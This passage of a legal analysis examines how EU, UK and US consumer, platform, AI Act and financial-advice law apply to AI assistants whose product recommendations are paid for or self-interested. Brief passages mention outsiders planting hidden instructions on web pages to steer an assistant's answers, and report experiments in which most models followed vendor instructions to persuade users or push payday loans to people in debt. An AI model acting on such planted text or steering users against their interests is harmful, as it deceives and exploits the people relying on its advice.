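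The phrase "editorial content in the media" is harder to apply to an assistant. The Commission's current guidance, from December 2021, interprets it broadly enough to cover influencers' posts, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025), a law firm's series on planned EU consumer legislation. Under the guidance, an influencer can also be a "virtual entity". If a post by a computer-generated character is editorial content, an assistant's product advice could be too, since users expect neither to be an advertisement. But an assistant writes to one person rather than to an audience, as an influencer does, and a court may hesitate to extend a ban that requires no proof of effect.

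The Commission's guidance isn't binding, so it can't settle the question. Luzak observes in *Influencer marketing as a potentially unfair commercial practice* that the Commission avoided black-and-white rules of interpretation. The Commission's advice on labels is close to the FTC's. According to Osborne Clarke, influencers must label each commercial message separately and prominently, even under a long-term deal. The brand that commissions or benefits from a hidden advertisement can also be liable, so the vacuum manufacturer could not leave compliance to the vendor.

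### When the vendor favours its own vacuum

Neither point 11 nor point 11a fits a vendor that promotes its own product, because nobody has paid it. Point 22 is usually a poor match too. Users know that a company runs the assistant, so a recommendation doesn't by itself suggest that the vendor has no business purpose. An assistant that claimed to own and love the vacuum would come much closer to posing as a consumer.

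Article 7(2) is more useful because it covers any commercial intent that isn't apparent from the context. Authorities disagree about when that intent is apparent in promotions of one's own products. Osborne Clarke reports that the Commission wants influencers to disclose such promotions, while Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the commercial intent was already obvious when influencers promoted their own companies. Under the German ruling, Amazon would probably need no extra label when Rufus recommends an Amazon-branded vacuum, but the ruling would not help a company whose general assistant recommends an affiliate's product sold under a different brand name.

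The vendor's legal position is worse if the assistant denies the connection. Article 6 forbids deceiving consumers about the motives for a commercial practice, about sponsorship, or about a trader's "affiliation or connection". A reply such as "I have no stake in which one you choose" would be a false statement as well as an omission.

Article 7(4a) may be the most useful provision, though it has attracted less attention. A trader that lets consumers search for products from different sellers must explain the main parameters that determine the ranking and their relative importance. According to the recitals, parameters include signals built into an algorithm and "other adjustment or demotion mechanisms". An instruction in the system prompt to put the house brand first seems to be such a mechanism. If it often determines the order, the vendor would have to mention it in a section that users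 can open directly from the results.

Online search engines are exempt from Article 7(4a), but only because a 2019 regulation on online platforms already requires them to publish their main ranking parameters. Classifying an assistant as a search engine would therefore mainly affect where the explanation appears, not whether one is required. McCann FitzGerald's *New Ranking Guidelines for Online Platforms and Search Engines* explains that the Commission's guidelines on that regulation encourage search engines to consider personalisation and user history when they identify those parameters. This would be relevant to an assistant that suggests more expensive flights because it remembers the user's salary.

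But the explanation can be quite general. Traders don't have to reveal their algorithms or explain the order of any particular list. A lenient authority might accept "We consider relevance, price, reviews and our commercial relationships", but few buyers would learn from it why they were shown a particular vacuum.

### Sellers who shape the assistant's sources

A manufacturer is responsible for its own claims even if it pays no vendor. The CMA's guidance gives the example of a clothing supplier that sells only to shops. The supplier must tell the shops the truth about its recycled materials, because shoppers will eventually rely on what it said. A manufacturer that publishes false battery figures for assistants to repeat is in much the same position.

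Several blacklist entries also apply to such manufacturers. Point 23c bans submitting or commissioning false reviews, and point 22 would cover a manufacturer that poses as a satisfied owner on a forum that assistants read. Honest pages break neither rule, even if they are easy for a language model to quote.

The vendor has received nothing, so an authority would have to argue that the vendor lacked professional diligence in choosing its sources. The Directive gives little guidance on how much checking diligence would require. An outsider who plants hidden instructions in order to sell something is also a trader.

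### Does advertising by a trusted chatbot exploit its users?

The provisions on hidden advertising are based on the assumption that a clear label solves the problem. A more radical argument is that advertising in a chatbot is unfair even with a label, because people trust the chatbot too much. In *From Large Language Models to Long Lasting Manipulations*, Mooij and Puri (2025) imagine someone who asks a chatbot for advice after a break-up. The chatbot recommends self-care and links to clothes and shoes. It may remember earlier conversations, and people may confide in it because it seems human. Mooij and Puri consider the argument that such advertising is manipulative by design, because developers chose these features.

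They also give the obvious reply that some people use an assistant only as a search engine. Somebody who asks for an apple pie recipe and sees an advertisement for baking tins isn't confiding in anyone. The same product can serve both kinds of user, so it is difficult to say that all advertising in it exploits vulnerability.

The Directive's rules on aggressive practices offer a way to separate the two situations. A trader uses "undue influence" if it exploits a position of power to apply pressure, even without threats or force, that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission's guidance says influencers may do this by abusing a relationship of trust. The CMA says a trader's expertise or a consumer's unfamiliarity with technology can create the necessary power. Both descriptions could fit an assistant, but the rules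 also require pressure, and a single polite recommendation of a vacuum hardly applies any.

The average-consumer standard is another obstacle, since a "circumspect" consumer might be expected to doubt a machine's shopping advice. *Compass Banca* (C-646/22, 2024) concerned an Italian lender that had offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The AGCM treated this as an aggressive practice that exploited the way the lender framed the offer. The Court of Justice kept the reasonably circumspect consumer as the standard but accepted that cognitive biases may still impair such a person's decisions. An authority could therefore argue that even circumspect consumers trust a fluent machine too readily.

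The same judgment also limits that argument, because the Court held that offering the two products together was not automatically aggressive or unfair. An authority must therefore show that a bias was likely to distort decisions in the particular circumstances. The e-book experiments provide some initial evidence for assistants, since a persuading assistant changed many people's choices while a neutral one had little effect. These results support a case against assistants instructed to persuade, but not against every advertisement in a chat window.

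Payday loans are a much clearer case than vacuums. Article 9 requires authorities to consider whether a trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. A user who describes serious money trouble has told the assistant about such a misfortune. It is unclear whether a vendor is "aware" of something that only its software has processed, but a vendor that instructed the assistant to promote payday loans to people in debt could hardly claim to be unaware. The law firm Wiggin (2022) reports that the 2021 guidance also calls vulnerability "dynamic and situational", so a generally careful person can be vulnerable on the evening they lose their job.

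Mooij and Puri discuss two ways to build this idea into regulation. Vendors could train assistants to recognise vulnerable questions and keep advertisements away from them. This would protect the person going through a break-up without banning advertisements for baking tins, but it would rely on the vendor's own software to identify who is vulnerable, and any biases in that software would affect the result. The law could instead limit how much personal history an advertisement may use, perhaps to ten data points. The limit would be clear, but regulators would have to inspect source code to enforce it, and a few well-chosen facts may be enough to exploit somebody. The first proposal seems better, especially since OpenAI already promises to keep ads away from some sensitive topics.

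### Enforcement so far

No European authority or consumer group appears to have brought a case over paid or self-interested recommendations by an AI assistant. The AGCM has come closest, with three investigations that it announced it had closed on 30 April (Italian Competition Authority, 2026). They concerned DeepSeek, the French company Mistral, and NOVA AI, a Turkish-run service that gives access to several companies' chatbots. The AGCM suspected all three of failing to warn users clearly that answers might be false.

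The companies promised permanent warnings about accuracy, in Italian, below the chat window, and the AGCM closed the cases without finding an infringement. NOVA AI also agreed to make clear that it only passes on other chatbots' answers and doesn't combine them. Breaking the commitments could lead to fines of €10,000 to €10 million, according to PPC Land. The warnings don't cover payment, but the cases show that unfair-practices law applies to free assistants and that an authority may want a warning where people type, not just in the terms of service.

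A separate Italian investigation concerns Meta favouring its own AI assistant. Meta gave Meta AI a prominent place in WhatsApp and adopted terms that would shut out rival chatbots, and in December 2025 the Italian Competition Authority (2025) imposed interim measures on the company. This is a competition case about access to WhatsApp, not a consumer case about what Meta AI recommends.

In Germany, the regional consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has won a ruling on who is responsible for a chatbot's statements. It sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose website chatbot described the two managing directors as "specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery", a title they didn't hold (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). Court papers published by the association show that Aesthetify switched the chatbot off as soon as it received a warning letter. The company later added an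 instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist.

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm nevertheless ruled that a chatbot's answers are the conduct of the company that deploys it, according to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*. By this reasoning, a vendor could not avoid responsibility for a misleading vacuum recommendation by blaming the model. However, Aesthetify's chatbot was advertising Aesthetify, and a court might treat a general assistant's remarks about other companies' products differently. The judgment was also not final as of June 2026, and the company could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

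Most work on hidden advertising still concerns influencers. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, found that hidden advertising was widespread in posts its members collected. Euroconsumers (2025), another consumer group, complains that its members repeatedly report breaches and that too often nothing happens. One of its examples is undisclosed promotion of diet pills and teas by Italian influencers. If authorities struggle to police advertisements that anyone can look up, they will find it even harder to police those in private chats.

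When national authorities act together against a breach that affects several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in those countries, or at least €2 million if the turnover is unknown. For a vendor with a turnover of €2 billion there, the maximum would be at least €80 million. Harmed consumers must also have access to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction.

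Article 12 could be just as useful, because it lets courts and authorities require a trader to prove its factual claims and treat a claim as false if the evidence is inadequate. Outsiders can't test OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but an authority could ask OpenAI to substantiate it. German law adds a presumption that an influencer's promotional post was paid for unless the influencer proves otherwise. If courts applied the same presumption to assistants, the vendor would have to show that it had not sold the recommendation.

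Competitors can also bring cases, as the second Peek & Cloppenburg did. The maker of the mid-priced vacuum that an assistant left out has more to gain from suing than any single buyer who overpaid.

### The United Kingdom

After leaving the EU, Britain re-enacted most of the Directive's rules, with changes, in provisions of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 that have applied since April 2025. The Act lists 32 practices that are always unfair, including paid editorial content and posing as a consumer, but it has no equivalent of point 11a. An undisclosed paid ranking in an assistant's answer is therefore not automatically unlawful as a search result, and the CMA would usually have to show that hiding the payment was likely to change consumers' decisions.

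British law is stricter in another respect. A trader who describes a product and gives its price is normally making an "invitation to purchase", and leaving out certain facts is then unlawful whatever effect the omission has. One such fact is the identity of anyone on whose behalf the trader is acting. If an assistant recommends a £300 vacuum for a fee, the CMA could argue that the assistant's vendor is acting for the manufacturer and must say so. The vendor would reply that it sold a mention and did not become the manufacturer's agent.

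The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on 9 March, tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built it. Penalties can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. In one example, a business whose agent finds customers the cheapest deals should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. Unlike the American Endorsement Guides, this guidance deals directly with an AI system that recommends products.

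The second document, the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), discusses the risk that an agent will not be a "faithful servant". It warns that steering consumers in ways that harm their economic interests "is likely to be unlawful". That could include steering them towards a vendor's own vacuum as well as a sponsor's, and the paper mentions no exception for labelled steering. But this is a research paper, and the Act has no general offence of steering. The CMA would still have to prove that the agent misled people, put undue pressure on them or fell short of professional diligence.

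### The same recommendation in Europe and the United States

Suppose an AI assistant's vendor has never promised independence. A manufacturer pays the vendor an extra commission to recommend its vacuum first, the assistant finds the vacuum in a product feed, and the answer doesn't mention the payment. In the United States, the FTC would have a good case, but it would have to prove that users didn't expect the payment and that it mattered to them. A first offence would probably lead to an order to stop, but no fine.

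In the EU, an authority could rely on point 11a if a court treated the AI's answer as a search result. It would need to prove only the payment and the missing disclosure, and it could seek a fine for the first breach where national law allowed one. If the court treated the answer as neither a search result nor editorial content, the authority would have to rely on Article 7(2) and show that the hidden payment was likely to change an average consumer's decision, which is close to what the FTC has to prove.

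A clear "paid by the manufacturer" label beside the vacuum would probably defeat the claims of hidden advertising in both Europe and the United States. To challenge the recommendation despite the label, a European authority would have to show undue influence or a lack of professional diligence, and the FTC would have to bring an unfairness claim.

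## What do EU platform and AI laws add?

To enforce the EU's ban on hidden paid rankings, an authority must first find the payment, and it can't see private chats. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online intermediaries, could help because it makes the largest services open parts of their systems to outsiders. The AI Act of 2024 bans some kinds of manipulation outright. Lawmakers drafted both laws before ChatGPT carried advertising.

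### Platform, search engine or neither?

A company's duties under the DSA depend on what kind of service it runs. An online platform stores information at its users' request and spreads it to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do. An online search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites, and may return results in any format. An assistant that answers only from its training does neither, so the DSA's rules on advertising and recommendations don't cover it.

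The rules that would most help a vacuum buyer apply only to platforms. Under Article 26, a platform must mark each ad clearly and in real time, name the advertiser and whoever paid for the ad, and explain the main reasons this user is seeing it. Article 27 requires a platform to set out in its terms the most significant criteria behind its recommendations and why some count for more than others. Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but it excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers, so it would add little on product steering even if it applied.

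The DSA defines an advertisement as information that promotes someone's message and that a platform presents "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information". A sentence in an assistant's answer could meet this definition if a manufacturer paid for it. The definition does not cover a recommendation of the vendor's own vacuum, because nobody paid for it. It also does not cover praise that the assistant picked up from a manufacturer's web pages or an attacker's hidden text.

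### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties this brings, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were in the category before (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web.

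| DSA duty | Online platforms | Very large search engines, now including ChatGPT | Assistants that are neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulative interfaces (Article 25) | Yes | No | No |
| Real-time ad labels (Article 26) | Yes | No | No |
| Published recommendation criteria (Article 27) | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly assessment of systemic risks (Article 34) | Very large ones only | Yes | No |
| A recommendation option without profiling (Article 38) | Very large ones only | Yes | No |
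| Public ad archive (Article 39) | Very large ones only | Yes | No |
| Data access for researchers (Article 40) | Very large ones only | Yes | No |

OpenAI will have to keep a public archive of ChatGPT's ads, but the DSA does not require it to label them in the chat. The duty to label them still comes from the law on unfair commercial practices. Amazon's marketplace, by contrast, is a platform, so an assistant built into it probably falls under the DSA's labelling rule.

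The Commission had a good reason not to call ChatGPT a platform. Platforms have a "safe harbour", which means they are generally not liable for what users upload until they know it is illegal. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the platform label would have implied that a model's output is other people's material. If a manufacturer had paid for a sentence about its vacuum, the AI vendor could then have tried to deny responsibility by calling the sentence the manufacturer's content.

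It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. Stan cites a Politico report that most conversations remain outside it. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, but they compare it to the designation of Snapchat, which covered the social network and not the messaging service. If the narrow reading is right, a vacuum recommendation would be covered when ChatGPT searched the web for it, but might not be when the model answered from what it learned in training. Users no longer choose when ChatGPT searches, since that choice is now automatic.

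Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a way around this problem. OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems", which may include the chat function. That seems a sensible reading, because the same model generates both kinds of answer, but it would bring the chat function into the risk assessment without necessarily making it subject to the other duties.

The decision also gives some support to the view that an assistant's answers count as search results under the blacklist of unfair practices, a point on which two Italian regulators disagreed. It doesn't settle the matter, because the Commission classified a whole service under a different law.

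### What the ad archive and researchers could reveal

Under Article 39, the archive must show each ad's content, the advertiser, the payer if different, when the ad ran and how many people it reached. It must also show whether the advertiser targeted particular groups and, if so, the main criteria it used. Each entry must stay public until a year after the ad last appeared. Researchers now have to use invented accounts to collect ChatGPT's ads, so the archive will be an improvement.

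ChatGPT's ad targeting may still escape disclosure. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) reports that OpenAI began showing ads in 31 European markets on 24 August. Advertisers supply "context hints", which are descriptions of the conversations, topics or keywords to which their products may be relevant. Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish these hints for every advertiser, because they would show whether a company had asked for its ads to be shown to people describing their symptoms or family troubles. OpenAI might reply that the disclosure duty covers only ads aimed at groups of people, and that a topic isn't a group. But people discussing their debts are a group in any ordinary sense, and an ad archive without the hints would omit most of what distinguishes chatbot advertising from older kinds.

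A secretly sold recommendation would belong in the archive too. The DSA defines ads as appearing on platforms, but Article 39 expressly extends to search engines, so a vendor would struggle to use the definition to keep paid sentences out. A vendor willing to hide the payment from users would probably leave it out of the archive as well, but at a greater risk, because the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DSA.

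Article 40 may let researchers check for hidden commercial influence. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and others can use data that is publicly accessible on the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already requesting internal data to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Vetted researchers could similarly ask OpenAI how its system ranks products and whether an advertiser's spending affects the order. OpenAI could object that the answer contains trade secrets, and the researchers would have to tie their request to a systemic risk, not just a suspicion about one brand.

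Commercial influence fits the DSA's definition of systemic risk. In the text published by the Council of the EU, the risks include effects on "a high-level of consumer protection", and companies must consider both their systems for selecting and presenting ads and "intentional manipulation of their service". OpenAI will therefore have to consider sellers and attackers who write web pages to manipulate ChatGPT's answers, even though they don't pay OpenAI. A few recommendations for overpriced vacuums would not amount to a systemic risk, but if OpenAI finds a serious risk, it must take reasonable and effective measures against it. The DSA leaves the choice of measures largely to the company.

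### Recommendations without a profile

Article 38 requires very large search engines to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things about someone. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks ChatGPT's memory of earlier sessions should count as profiling, so an option to switch it off might satisfy the rule. That option would help a user whose assistant suggests more expensive flights because they once mentioned their salary.

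But someone might mention their job, location and health in a single conversation before asking what to buy, and the assistant will use all of it even with memory off. Ignoring those details would make its answers much worse, and the DSA doesn't explain when using them counts as profiling. An answer that involved no profiling could still be commercially influenced, since a vendor could promote the same sponsored vacuum to everybody.

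### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act avoids the problem of classification, because its ban on manipulation applies to any AI system. Under Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, a practice is illegal if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
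3. Someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, to someone else or to a group.

An assistant instructed to promote certain products and hide its intent could well meet the first three, since such assistants changed many people's choices in the e-book experiments. But those participants suffered no significant harm, and neither would most buyers who paid €40 too much for a vacuum.

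An authority could try adding up the losses, as the FTC could in an unfairness case. The ban covers harm to groups, and the Act's recitals mention harm that accumulates over time. A vendor would answer that each person's loss is still trivial, however many people are affected, and no court seems to have decided the question. The vendor's position looks stronger for vacuums, since the ban was meant for serious abuses and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

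Ordinary advertising is even less likely to breach the AI Act's ban on manipulation. The recitals say that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with the law, are not in themselves manipulative. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 add that using AI to personalise ads isn't inherently manipulative, and they distinguish manipulation from persuasion that is open about its aims. A clearly labelled ad below an answer would easily comply. A hidden paid placement breaks other laws, so it can't rely on the recital, but an authority would still have to prove significant harm.

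Payday loans are the most likely exception. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. The guidelines include the example of an algorithm that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor areas who are in desperate financial trouble. An assistant that promoted payday loans to users in debt on its vendor's instructions would be doing much the same thing. Most models in the experiments followed such an instruction.

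The ban is a poor fit for influence that comes from outside the vendor. A vendor whose assistant repeats a manufacturer's flattering page has not itself used a manipulative technique. According to the recitals, an intention to distort behaviour may not be presumed when the cause was outside the vendor's control and the vendor could not reasonably have foreseen it. Hidden instructions on web pages are now quite foreseeable, so this would not excuse every vendor that failed to guard against them.

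Since August 2026, Article 50 has also required companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It doesn't require them to reveal who paid for the answer. A notice with only the words "you are talking to an AI" might even help a vendor that sells its recommendations, since many people expect a machine to be impartial.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, has changed little for AI recommendations. The National Law Review reports that it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and banned apps that make fake nude images, neither of which concerns recommending products.

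### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which could matter more to assistants than either of these laws. Its stated aim is to protect consumers as well online as offline, according to the European Commission's *Commission strengthens consumer protection laws, making them fit for the digital age* (2026). The Act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and keep the substance of the old rules. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations. Breaking any of them would automatically be an unfair practice.

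Article 10 of the proposal would ban all traders from running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the DSA, but the ban would apply whether an assistant was a platform, a search engine or neither. It would also apply when no one had paid for a recommendation, so it could cover a vendor that secretly favours its own vacuum. Its effect would depend largely on whether the text of an answer is part of the "interface". The answer is most of what the user sees in a chat window, and the vendor's instructions to the model are as much design decisions as the colour of a button is, although a vendor would say that "interface" refers to buttons and layout.

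A new rule on influencers would require the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration" on each paid communication. It probably won't cover assistants, because it defines influencers as traders who use "their popularity among their audience" to promote products, and ChatGPT, though popular, doesn't have a following the way a celebrity does.

The rules on personalisation are narrow. One article would bar traders from using profiling to target ads at people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, or from basing such ads on sensitive data such as health. The Commission's preferred option had included a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit vulnerability, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this article doesn't contain it. Another article would restrict personalised prices for minors and vulnerable people. It would not obviously apply to an assistant that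 shows a richer user more expensive flights, since each flight may cost the same for everyone.

The proposal also has rules on AI agents that act for consumers. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the proposal would protect people well enough when they use such agents. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the law would not apply until a year after it enters into force, so it will probably not bind any vendor before late 2028.

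### Does Europe need another law?

DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, and Alliance Digitale, a French digital marketing association, hold that existing law is enough. DIGITALEUROPE's *DFA Industry Joint Letter March 2026* (2026) cites an October 2024 opinion by the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the evidence behind planned laws. The Board found the case for the Act insufficiently robust, but its opinion came two years before the proposal and well before ChatGPT carried ads.

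Consumer and digital rights groups want EU law to go further. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) puts the financial harm from unfair digital practices at €7.9 billion or more a year and calls for new core concepts in consumer law and an end to misleading design. The Commission estimates that its proposal would prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including wasted time. Neither figure isolates harm from AI recommendations, so both are better evidence for general reform than for any particular rule on chatbots.

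European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, mainly objects that the proposal leaves too much to users. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, its policy adviser Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes a blacklist of ten manipulative designs but criticises the treatment of addictive features, which include some AI interactions. Companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. The Commission considered turning them off by default but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt business models. In its consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in.

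The same objection applies to hidden influence, because a setting that turns off personalised recommendations, like the request for a comparison table, helps only people who already suspect the assistant. Domínguez de Olazábal also treats vulnerability as situational, as the Commission's 2021 guidance does, and counts tiredness and loneliness among its causes. The proposal would protect people whose judgment is impaired by a sufficiently serious misfortune or circumstance. That probably wouldn't cover someone who is merely lonely and chats with an assistant every evening.

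The industry groups are right that a secretly paid recommendation is usually illegal already. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often forbids deceptive design too, but says it has spread anyway. If that is right, the proposal's changes to enforcement may matter more than its new bans. Under the proposal, the Commission could itself investigate a vendor for infringements across much of the EU and fine it up to 6% of worldwide turnover. National authorities now have to coordinate such cases among themselves.

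## When does an assistant's answer count as regulated financial advice?

Consumer law usually lets a vendor accept payment for a recommendation if it clearly discloses the payment. Financial advisers face stricter rules, which can require them to put the client's interests first and sometimes to refuse commissions. But those rules apply only to regulated advice, and financial regulators have mostly treated general-purpose assistants as if they don't give any.

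Suppose a 34-year-old tells an assistant that they earn $70,000 a year and hope to retire at 65, and asks where to invest $10,000. The assistant might only explain index funds, which track a whole market instead of picking shares. It might recommend a type of fund, or name one fund and tell the user to buy it.

| The assistant's answer | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
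| "Index funds spread risk and tend to be cheap" | Probably not advice | Information | Information |
| "At your age, put most of it in a global share index fund" | Probably investment advice | Generic advice, outside the definition | Usually outside the definition |
| "At your age, put $8,000 in this fund", naming it | Investment advice | Personal recommendation | Advice on a particular investment |

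The table covers only the content of the answer. Whether the vendor needs a licence also depends on the kind of business it runs and, in the United States, on whether anyone pays for the advice.

### Compensation under the Advisers Act

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 applies to anyone who "for compensation, engages in the business of advising others" about securities, such as shares, bonds and funds. In 1987, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, said that advice doesn't have to be a firm's main activity. Under their reading, a firm is normally in the business of advising if it presents itself as an adviser, charges for advice, or gives specific advice more than rarely. Recommending a category such as mutual funds is specific enough.

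A popular assistant presumably answers questions like our investor's very often. Its vendor could argue that it sells general-purpose software and that investment answers are incidental. The Act excludes some incidental advice, but only from listed groups such as lawyers, accountants, teachers and brokers, and software companies are not among them.

SEC staff also interpret "compensation" broadly, as any economic benefit. It can be a single fee that covers advice together with other services, and it need not come from the person advised. A $20 monthly subscription that pays for recipes, computer code and investment answers could therefore qualify. The link between payment and advice is weaker on a free tier supported by ads. An ad for running shoes below our investor's answer has little to do with the advice, but with an ad for a stockbroker, the company earns money from the investment question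 itself. A commission for each brokerage account that users open would be the clearest case of compensation. No court seems to have decided whether advertising revenue alone is enough.

The fact that a machine wrote the answer does little to help the vendor. "Robo-advisers", which choose portfolios by algorithm, have registered with the SEC for years. The SEC's rule for internet advisers describes advice that software generates "based on personal information each client supplies", which is very close to what happens in our example. However, that rule only covers which advisers may register with the SEC instead of with the states, not who counts as an adviser.

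### *Lowe v. SEC* and the publisher's exclusion

A vendor's best defence is probably that it is a publisher. The Act excludes genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation", and the Supreme Court interpreted that exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran an advisory firm until the SEC revoked its registration, after he was convicted of offences including taking a client's money. He kept selling investment newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop him.

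The Court ruled for Lowe, holding that Congress had mainly wanted to regulate personalised advice and that his newsletters qualified for the exclusion as long as his dealings with subscribers stayed "entirely impersonal". It also looked at whether the newsletters offered disinterested commentary rather than a promoter's sales material, and whether they came out regularly rather than in response to market events.

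An assistant's answer to our investor does not easily meet any of these requirements, because it is written for one person, uses that person's age and income, and appears when they ask. The vendor might compare its model to a reference book that everyone buys and each reader opens at a different page. That comparison suits a question like "What is an index fund?", where most users would get much the same answer, but not an answer that begins "At your age". And because the Act regulates firms rather than individual answers, a vendor that regularly gives personal advice can't avoid regulation by showing that many of its other answers are impersonal.

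The requirement that commentary be disinterested matters most for hidden influence. If a fund manager pays to be recommended, or the vendor promotes its own affiliate's fund, the answer resembles the sales material that the Court contrasted with genuine publishing. The payment would weaken the vendor's claim to the exclusion and help prove compensation.

Three of the eight justices who heard the case agreed with the result for a different reason. Justice White, writing for them, thought Lowe was an adviser under the Act but the First Amendment protected his newsletters. In his view, the government may require a license from someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and exercises judgment for that client. An assistant that only answers questions arguably doesn't do that, but an agent that invests the $10,000 itself comes much closer. In 2006 the SEC settled a case against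 Weiss Research, a newsletter publisher, on the basis that it was an unregistered adviser because subscribers could have its tips traded automatically in their accounts.

American regulators have said much more about licensed firms than about AI developers. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reminded its members in 2024 that its existing rules apply when they use generative AI. In October 2026 the SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC's chairman to explain its view of investment advice from AI agents. Their letter concerns trading agents on retail brokerage platforms but also raises "the accountability of AI developers", according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On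 Brokerage AI Agents*. The SEC does not seem to have said publicly whether a company like OpenAI should register.

### Personal recommendations in the European Union

The EU's main investment law, MiFID II, defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about one or more transactions in financial instruments. Under a 2017 regulation, the recommendation must be presented as suitable for the person or based on their circumstances, and it must concern a step such as buying, selling or holding a *particular* instrument. A recommendation issued exclusively to the public doesn't count.

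Telling our investor to buy a global share index fund is therefore generic advice, while naming the fund turns it into a personal recommendation. In a chat, a user who hears that an index fund would suit them will naturally ask "Which one?", and the assistant will probably answer with the user's age and income still in its context. It would make little sense to judge that second reply in isolation. Stored memory raises the same issue, because an assistant that remembers a user's salary may take it into account even when the user asks only for a good fund.

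MiFID II exempts people who give investment advice in the course of another professional activity, provided that nobody pays them specifically for the advice. A vendor could argue that providing an assistant is the other activity and that its subscription fee is not a payment specifically for advice. This is more favourable to vendors than the American approach, under which a single fee for all services can count as compensation for advice. A premium plan for finance, or a fund manager's payment for each recommendation, would put the exemption at risk.

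In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, told investment firms that they must still act in clients' best interests when they use AI and that their boards remain responsible. This applies even when staff use public tools such as ChatGPT. In March 2025 ESMA warned consumers against relying on public AI tools to invest, because financial regulators neither authorise nor supervise them. It did not explain in that warning why a tool that recommends a particular fund to a particular person wouldn't need authorisation.

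### The United Kingdom's regulatory perimeter

In Britain, a company needs permission from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) if it carries on a listed financial activity by way of business. Lawyers call the boundary around those activities the perimeter. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the FCA's board commissioned, notes that the Treasury sets the perimeter and the FCA can only recommend changes. The test depends on the activity, so it can apply to a bank, a technology company or "even a dentist".

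One listed activity is advising someone on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment. Since 2018, most firms that already hold a licence have needed permission for this only when they make a personal recommendation. The older, wider definition still applies to companies without a licence, so an unlicensed vendor could be giving regulated advice when its assistant praises a named fund to an investor, even if the answer ignores everything the investor has said about themselves.

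The FCA nevertheless treats general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit. Tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The distinction depends on the product's purpose, so our investor could get the same sentence from ChatGPT and a specialised investing app, but only the app's operator might need a licence.

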